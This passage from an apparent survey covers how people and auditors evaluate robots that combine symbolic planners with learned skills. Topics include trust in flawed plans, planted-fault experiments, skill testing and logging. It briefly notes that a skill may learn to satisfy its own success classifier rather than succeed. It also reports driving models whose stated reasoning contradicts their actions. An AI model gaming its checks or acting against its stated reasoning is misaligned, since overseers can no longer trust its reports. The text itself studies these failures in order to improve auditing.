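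| Explanation | Goal identified (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood a written description of the next action about as well as the video, but the description barely helped them identify the goal. Those who were "very confident" after reading it were right in only 21 per cent of cases. A symbolic plan would probably do better, because a step such as "pick up the key" is more informative than a joystick direction. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on ratings of clarity. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation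 and use ratings only as a supplement.

A person can use a decision tree to calculate the agent's action. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues noted that researchers had measured how long people take to work out a model's output in other areas of machine learning, but not in reinforcement learning. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had 50 people use a tree that imitates a neural agent to work out the action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations, and recorded their answers, times and trust ratings.

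The tree contains questions such as "is F13 at most 0.81?", where F13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Nobody has worked out what these numbers mean. A participant can therefore reach the right answer by comparing numbers, without learning anything about ghosts or mazes. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree improved understanding or trust.

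A person who follows such a tree perfectly can predict the tree's actions, but not necessarily the network's. In a separate test with a simulated lunar lander, one of Qian and colleagues' trees chose the same action as its network in 78 per cent of states but earned only 46 per cent of the network's reward. A few different actions at critical moments can change the whole landing.

### Trust in plans that read well

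People generally like to see a robot's plan. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants told a robot in ordinary language to set a table, prepare a snack and clean up. They rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when the plan was hidden. One participant used the list of steps to find where the system had misunderstood a request. A visible plan can therefore help people catch such mistakes before the robot moves. But the ratings don't measure how many misunderstandings people missed, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing the plan from the effect of being able to edit it.

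*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. The 248 participants worked with a language-model assistant on six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan in plain English, then turned each main step into one software action, such as a bank transfer. This resembles a two-level system, although the lower level runs software instead of moving a robot arm.

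Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. After reading a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right result. The figures below are for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution. Their trust in the flawed plans is calculated from the share who rightly distrusted them.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan (%) | Result was correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
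| Exchange currency | flawed | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79 | 78 |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 90 | 44 |
| Set alarms | correct | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | correct | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81 | 6 |

In the study by He and colleagues, people trusted the flawed plans 86 per cent of the time on average and the correct ones 87 per cent. The researchers scored trust as "calibrated" when a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50 per cent, the same as someone would get by trusting every plan.

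This measure exaggerates over-trust in the credit card bill task. The plan had a flaw but still led to the right result 78 per cent of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is much clearer evidence of over-trust. The user wanted to make two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant turned each main step into only one action, so it always left out one of the exchanges. The instructions had explained this rule, but the combined step still looks sensible.

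The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most people trusted the plan, and even after the assistant carried it out, only 37 per cent judged the result correctly. Across all tasks and groups, people judged results more accurately than plans, getting 64 per cent of the results right.

Letting people edit the plans raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but people also damaged plans that had been correct. On the alarm task, success was 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that couldn't edit, compared with 75 and 82 per cent in those that could. Editing also increased mental effort. Checking each action during execution raised success on the trip task from 6 to 23 per cent among people who couldn't edit the plan, but it didn't consistently help on the other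 tasks.

The participants had no money of their own at stake, and they read plain English without preconditions or effects. A formal description might have made the flaws easier to find by giving conditions to check at every step, but *STL* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested whether people could check a system's behaviour from rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always or eventually happen. The results suggest that such rules are not naturally easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how well they understand the rules. PDDL operators are simpler than many temporal rules, so they may be easier to check, but that would have to be tested separately.

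### An experiment with planted faults

These experiments don't establish how planners that select learned skills affect any of the four measures. Sreedharan and colleagues' findings on preferences and faster puzzle-solving concern explanations of a game's rules. Edmonds and colleagues measured prediction on a robot with hand-designed motions, and He and colleagues measured error detection with a software assistant. A direct test would show people the same learned skills with and without a visible plan, plant faults at each of the three links between plan and world, and compare how many faults people detect.

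Engineers could use the door robot for this, recording its runs once so that both groups watch identical movements. One group would see only the video, while the other would also see the plan, the current step and the symbolic state.

| Link | Planted fault | What the video shows | What the plan display shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data to symbol | the classifier accepts a gripper that is only in front of the key | the robot leaves the hook with an empty gripper | HasKey is true |
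| Operator to skill | GoToDoor stops 6 cm from the handle, too far for OpenDoor to work | a gap between gripper and handle | AtDoor is true |
| Skill to motion | OpenDoor takes a path through the glass on the shelf | the elbow moves towards the glass | nothing about the glass |

Participants would press a button as soon as they thought something was wrong, then say what it was. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a similar task, in which people try to identify why an agent failed. Experimenters could also measure prediction by pausing the video just before OpenDoor and asking participants whether the door will open.

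The plan could help or harm, depending on the fault. One person may read "HasKey," check the gripper, and notice sooner that the key is missing, while another may believe the display and stop looking. In the glass example, the display contains nothing useful and can only draw attention away from the arm. The researchers would therefore have to report each link separately, because a gain on one could cancel out a loss on another.

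They would also need runs without faults, since a person who presses the button every time detects everything. A standard measure that allows for this is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty runs that people flag, F is the share of good runs that they flag by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people without the plan flag 80 per cent of the faulty runs and 40 per cent of the good ones, which gives a d′ of 1.09. If people with the plan flag 80 and 10 per cent, their d′ is 2.12, and the plan has made them better at telling the runs apart. If they flag 60 and 20 per cent, their d′ is still 1.09. They can tell good from bad as well as before, but they have become more trusting and miss twice as many faults.

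Faults should be rare, because people who expect one in every second run will watch more closely than they would at work. Each participant could see 20 runs, three of them with a fault, one for each link. A third group could see the plan with an automatic verdict on whether it violates a precondition or misses its goal, like the explanations in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025). The plans in all three faulty runs would pass, since they are valid according to the operators. This group would show whether a correct verdict on the plan makes people less likely to notice a fault in the robot.

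Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a rise in detection on one link from 60 to 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 385 in each group to find a fall from 60 to 50 per cent. An experiment as large as that of He and colleagues could therefore reveal a large benefit from the plan but would probably miss a modest increase in over-trust.

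## Can an auditor find a fault and say where it lies?

An auditor can gather more evidence than someone watching the robot, because they can read the planner's operators, run each skill hundreds of times, add sensors and replay recordings. With a two-level system, they can search the planner's model before use, test the skills against it, and later compare a record of what happened with what the operators predicted.

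### Searching the operators

The door robot's model is small enough to check completely. The auditor begins with the starting state, in which only DoorClosed holds, applies every operator whose preconditions are met, and writes down each new state. They repeat this from each new state until no more appear. Five propositions allow 32 states, but the robot can reach only nine. The door is open in two of the nine, and HasKey is true in both, so no sequence of these operators opens the door without the key.

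The search can also find sequences nobody intended. Suppose the building's rules forbid the robot to walk away from an unlocked door. The search finds that the robot can break this rule by unlocking the door and then running GoToHook. That sequence doesn't help a planner reach the goal of an open door, but the planner might produce it if a user changed the goal halfway through. The auditor can show the exact sequence to the engineers, who can add a precondition to GoToHook.

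So far the search assumes that every classifier is right. To drop that assumption, the auditor can use ten propositions, five for the facts and five for the classifiers' readings. This gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. Take the rule that the robot must never pull at a locked door, and assume that UnlockDoor does nothing if the gripper is empty. The auditor then lets one classifier at a time be wrong:

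- If HasKey is wrong, the robot wastes an attempt at unlocking. DoorUnlocked still correctly reads false, so OpenDoor doesn't start.
- If DoorUnlocked is wrong, the robot pulls at a locked door.

DoorUnlocked therefore needs the more reliable sensor. This changes if the planner assumes that each skill had its stated effects. A wrong HasKey is then enough to break the rule, because UnlockDoor turns an empty gripper in front of the lock and the planner still records the door as unlocked.

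Complete searches soon become difficult as the vocabulary grows. Thirty propositions allow more than a billion states, and in a room with six objects, one predicate with two slots adds 36 propositions. Tools for larger models can handle many states at once, but they can still run out of time or memory.

When a search finds no fault, that result also holds only for the planning model. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) describe a household agent whose language model can write only actions that the operators allow, so its plans never violate a stated precondition. They point out that this guarantee carries over to the environment only if the operators are sound and the agent has identified the right objects. For the door robot, the search can't rule out that the arm opens the door by leaning on it or breaks something the planner has no proposition for.

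### Testing the skills

The auditor then has to check that the skills do what their operators specify. If a skill fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 per cent or more, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be less than 5 per cent, so an auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can put the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, the upper limit is 9.5 per cent after 30 trials with no failures, and about 1.6 per cent after 300 trials with one failure.

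Suppose a plan uses seven skills and each has passed 300 trials. A plan can't fail more often than its skills do in total, so adding the seven limits of about 1 per cent each gives about 7 per cent. This is pessimistic because it assumes every skill fails as often as its limit allows. If the seven failure rates added up to more than 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in all 2,100 trials would be below e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The limit for the whole plan is therefore about 1 per cent if the trials are independent, but they may not be. If engineers tested every skill on the same cloudy day, they would have missed any fault that sunlight causes, however many trials they ran.

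Both limits apply only to conditions like those tested, so the auditor has to start each skill from where the previous one actually stops. If GoToDoor sometimes stops too far from the handle, so that OpenDoor fails one time in three, ten trials of OpenDoor from where GoToDoor stops have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

Somebody or something other than the robot's own classifier also has to judge success, since a skill may have learned to satisfy that classifier.

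### What to record during use

A record of success or failure alone does little to help an auditor find a cause. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) recommends tracing errors through action sequences, state changes, collisions, object movements and key video frames. This is a lot of data, and how engineers organise it matters.

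Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, tested this with AI coding agents, which wrote robot programs and repaired them after seeing reports of simulated runs. The programs called named skills for perception, grasping and motion. The researchers varied how finely the reports divided each run:

| Report covers | Average success after repair (%) | Hanging up a wrench (%) | Packing syringes (%) |
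|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 25 | 7 | 90 |
| Each motion | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| Each skill | 52 | 90 | 50 |

In the wrench task, agents that saw only the outcome kept changing the final reach, where the failure became visible. The error came earlier, when the robot misjudged the position of the wrench's ring. Reports on each skill exposed this error, while reports on each motion left out perception. The syringe task had the opposite result, because a syringe lying across the opening of its container already shows what went wrong. These results support recording a run at the level of the planner's steps, although they come from AI agents in simulation, and human investigators may use logs differently.

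The form of the measurements mattered too. Success was 30 per cent when the reports gave positions in room coordinates and 40 per cent when they gave the same positions relative to the objects. For the door robot, "gripper 6 cm left of the handle" is therefore probably a more useful entry than two sets of coordinates.

A suitable log for the door robot would contain:

| Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
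|---|---|
| The user's instruction and the goal given to the planner | to find a goal that doesn't match the request |
| Symbolic state, with each classifier's confidence | to separate a clear reading from a borderline one |
| Chosen operator and its predicted effects | to know what should have happened |
| Effects observed afterwards | to find the earliest mismatch |
| Camera images, gripper forces and motor commands | to check the symbols against something else |
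| Version of every operator, classifier and controller | to rerun the same system later |

Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a memory of this kind for a robot that handles surgical instruments, in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*. The system stores decisions, observed changes and visual evidence, and it can add entries but not change old ones. They haven't yet tested the complete system, but one of their experiments shows why the images matter. They trained a robot to put objects in the "highlighted" container, which was marked with a coloured ring in the camera image. The robot chose correctly in 10 of 10 trials with the ring and in 5 of 10 without it. The written instruction was the same each time, so a text log couldn't have explained the five errors, and the log has to keep each image exactly as the network received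 it, including any ring.

### Checking effects while the robot moves

A robot can also use its symbolic state to catch some failures as they happen. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, describe a system called PACTS, in which each skill's network generates two things together: the next movements, and a belief between 0 and 1 for each predicate at each coming moment. It works as follows:

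1. The planner finds a plan, and the robot starts its first skill.
2. The network generates a short run of movements with matching beliefs, and the robot carries out the beginning of that run.
3. The system treats every predicate with a belief above 0.5 as true, and checks whether the skill's effects hold.
4. If they hold, or the skill has ended, the planner makes a new plan from the current symbolic state. If not, the network generates the next movements from a new image.

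In one simulated run, Quartey and colleagues had the robot open a barrier and then push a block through to its target. They closed the barrier again while the robot was pushing. The system detected the change, replanned, reopened the barrier and finished the task. The researchers don't report how often this recovery works.

These beliefs are hard to audit because they are forecasts, which the network makes before it receives the next image. Each new image corrects the following forecast, but a log of the beliefs would contain no separate observation to compare them with. The same network also chooses the movements, so if it mistakes a hovering gripper for one that holds the key, it may both move on towards the door and report HasKey.

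Generating the two together often makes the beliefs more accurate. In the barrier game, the best version of PACTS reached 93.8 per cent accuracy on predicates, against 79.4 per cent for a separate predictor. Results on two simulated kitchen tasks were mixed. One version of PACTS scored 90.7 per cent against its separate predictor's 84.0, and another scored 82.5 against 88.3. A separate predictor may still be worth logging even when it is less accurate, because it is less likely to make the same mistake as the controller.

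### Four causes, one log

Suppose the door robot stops in front of a door that is still closed, and the auditor opens this log. The numbers are the classifiers' confidence that each proposition is true.

| Time | Operator | Preconditions | Predicted effect | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | GoToHook | none | AtHook | AtHook 0.98 |
| 0:14 | PickUpKey | AtHook 0.98 | HasKey | HasKey 0.71 |
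| 0:22 | GoToDoor | none | AtDoor | AtDoor 0.97 |
| 0:43 | UnlockDoor | AtDoor 0.97, HasKey 0.68 | DoorUnlocked | DoorUnlocked 0.04 |

The easiest check is to replay the plan through the operators. *NSDL* (2026) uses symbolic replay to sort failed plans for teams of robots. Of 560 plans in one test, 109 contained an impossible step, 143 never reached the goal and 18 were too long. In 55 of those 109, the impossible step was taking something from a closed cabinet. The door robot's plan passes the replay check, so the planner isn't at fault and the auditor can concentrate on UnlockDoor.

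At least four different events would have produced exactly this log:

| Fault | What happened | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbolic state before the step | the gripper was empty, so HasKey was wrong | the gap between the gripper's fingers, or its weight |
| Wrong operator | the gripper was 6 cm from the lock, where UnlockDoor never works | the measured distance, and more runs from there |
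| Failed skill | the robot held the key within reach, but it slipped | force readings, and more runs from the same position |
| Wrong symbolic state after the step | the lock opened, but the classifier missed it | a switch inside the lock |

The low confidence in HasKey is a reason to check the gripper first, but it is only a hint, because a classifier can be confident and wrong, especially if the skill has learned to satisfy it. Nothing else in the log distinguishes the four cases. Both the "preconditions" and "reading afterwards" columns come from the classifiers that may be at fault, so the auditor needs a sensor that doesn't depend on them.

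Even with good sensors, an auditor can't tell from a single run whether the operator is wrong or the skill occasionally fails. If UnlockDoor fails in all ten runs from 6 centimetres and works in all ten from 2 centimetres, the operator lacks a precondition. If it works in nine runs out of ten from both distances, the skill is unreliable. The specification determines whether the engineers should change the operator or the skill. If it requires UnlockDoor to work wherever AtDoor is true, a failure at 6 centimetres is a fault in the skill.

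A wrongly stated goal produces the same symbolic record as a correct run, so an auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the goal with the user's original instruction. If the user meant the office door but the planner received the storeroom door, every prediction in the log comes true and the robot stops in front of an open storeroom.

A simulator can help narrow down the fault. *Fail2Progress* (2025) describes a robot that predicts the relations between objects after each skill and compares its prediction with what it observes and with a simulation. If the simulation agrees with the real outcome, the robot treats its symbolic prediction as wrong. For the door robot, a simulated UnlockDoor would also fail from 6 centimetres, which suggests that the fault is in the operator. But if the real gripper was empty or the key slipped, a simulation built from the logged state would start with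 the key in the gripper and open the lock, so it couldn't distinguish between those two faults.

When the evidence doesn't identify the fault, the auditor can give a probability for each possible cause. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for robots that grasp a tool and then use it, because a poor grasp and a poor movement can look alike. Suppose that earlier tests of the door robot put the chance of an empty gripper at 50 per cent after a log like this one, a missing precondition at 30 and a slip at 20. A sensor in the fingers reports an object 95 per cent of the time when the key is there and 10 per cent when it isn't. If the sensor reports an object, the chances become about 10, 54 and 36 per cent. An empty gripper is now unlikely, but the reading doesn't help distinguish the other two causes, so the auditor should measure the distance to the lock next.

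Investigators also need a rule for errors that cause other errors. If the key never left the hook, the failure appeared in UnlockDoor but began about 30 seconds earlier, in PickUpKey. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes a failure to the original error, unless the robot corrected that error within its next three planning attempts. Three people independently applied the rule to 30 failed runs, and all three agreed on six of the seven in the "task planning" category. To assign more specific causes, the reviewers also used the simulator's record of the objects. Investigators in a real building have no such record and would probably find it harder to agree.

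### Auditing a single end-to-end model

A vision-language-action model that opens the door by itself has no operators to search, but statistical testing works just as well on it. If it completes the whole task 300 times without failing, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with the same confidence as before, and the auditor doesn't have to add up failure rates for separate skills. But unlike a planner, the model makes no predictions along the way that the auditor can compare with the scene when it fails.

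Albinhassan and colleagues traced failures in both kinds of system to the earliest stage that prevented success. Their symbolic agent failed in 4.5 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, because its representation of the scene was incomplete or wrong, such as when it missed a fork against a tabletop. It failed in another 1.0 per cent although its representation was good enough. Models that chose each action directly from images failed in 39.8 per cent of tasks because an action didn't work as intended, and another 48.8 per cent were classed as ending without reaching the goal. That last category describes how a run ended more than why, since it includes going round in circles and giving up early. The simulator carried out the high-level actions, so the symbolic agent had no learned motor skills that could fail. An auditor of a real robot would have to consider more causes.

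Some end-to-end models write out their reasoning before they act, so an auditor can read it. *Do What You Say* (2025) warns of a gap between such a written plan and the physical outcome of the model's actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two agree in six versions of a driving model. Each version describes the scene, justifies a decision, names a manoeuvre, then outputs a path for the car. A second AI model judged about 20,000 scenes from Germany. In a check on 100 examples, it agreed with the majority of four people 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the question.

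| What the judge compared | Consistent in the worst version (%) | Consistent in the best version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description and camera image | 45.7 | 76.9 |
| Justification and scene description | 67.5 | 89.9 |
| Named manoeuvre and justification | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| Path and named manoeuvre | 51.6 | 82.5 |
| Path and justification | 38.0 | 71.1 |
| All of these | 25.0 | 61.4 |

The justification and the named manoeuvre nearly always agree, so the text is likely to convince a reader. The path departs from the named manoeuvre much more often. The version with the most accurate paths was fully consistent in only 43.4 per cent of scenes, and the most consistent version had paths about 4 per cent less accurate. In a harder test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The best version's reasoning and path were both correct in only 7.6 per cent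 of them, although none of the models had trained on artificial images. In one scene, a model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

Agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action either. Foutter and colleagues show that a model must pass all these checks if its reasoning determines its actions, but it can also pass them while choosing its path some other way. *Fast ECoT* (2025) more directly tests whether the action depends on the reasoning, by stopping a robot model partway through its reasoning and making it act. If the action hardly differs from the one it would have chosen after finishing, the missing reasoning had little influence. The measured dependence was notably low when the model had to act before writing any reasoning.

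An auditor can intervene in the same way on a two-level system by replacing one step of the plan and seeing whether the movement changes. In SDRL it has to change, because the planner chooses which controller runs. NS-VLA might move much as before, since removing its plan at run time hardly affected its success. The test is worth running on any system with a readable plan before anyone relies on that plan to explain an accident.

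### When the robot changes its own symbols

An audit describes a system at one point in time, but some systems are meant to change. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSYNC, a robot system that starts with some skills, predicates and operators and learns more from tasks it fails. For example, a robot that can't pick up a hammer from a half-closed drawer uses reinforcement learning to practise in simulation until it can pull the drawer open. It then invents a predicate that separates open drawers from closed ones, which the researchers call IsOpen, and adds it to the preconditions for picking things up. The next time, the planner has the robot open the drawer before reaching for the hammer.

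This is useful behaviour, and a reader can see the revised operator. But the new skill also puts the robot in situations that its older classifiers were not trained on. Pushing a block away from the hammer may nudge the drawer, for example, and IsOpen may then return the wrong value. Li and colleagues call this "semantic drift", and they prevent it by retraining the old classifiers at each stage. Without retraining, the success rate in a block-stacking task fell from 67 to 28 per cent on familiar arrangements and from 84 to 47 per cent on new ones.

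Either choice undermines an earlier audit. If the engineers leave the classifiers alone, the accuracy that the auditor measured may no longer hold. If they retrain the classifiers, the same name refers to a different test. Rechecking the operators is easy, since a sixth proposition only doubles the door robot's possible states from 32 to 64, but retesting the skills takes a lot of work. Even a skill whose network hasn't changed may now start from new positions. An investigator also needs the old classifiers to interpret old logs.

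Li and colleagues report that ReSYNC learns new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Their figures support this in two of the three simulated domains with several stages of training. In the third, the drawer domain, success on the first stage's tasks fell from 95 and 96 per cent after that stage to 74 and 78 per cent after the second. A certificate based on the earlier tests would have overstated the robot's reliability on those tasks by about 20 percentage points. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the system after each audit, adding new symbols and skills to a separate copy, and releasing that copy only after it has passed the tests again.

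### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to make their operation traceable for their intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

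These duties don't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a recent amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education. For high-risk AI inside certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

Many robots will fall outside these rules even then. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, reports that the amendment exempts machinery from the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI and leaves the matter to the EU's Machinery Regulation. If the door robot counts as machinery, that regulation would set its maker's duties. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies self-evolving systems as the central issue under the regulation, which could matter for a robot like ReSYNC's if it kept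 learning after it was sold.

A log can also meet a general duty to record events but leave out what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. The door robot's log, for example, might record every movement on the way to the storeroom but omit the user's request to open the office.
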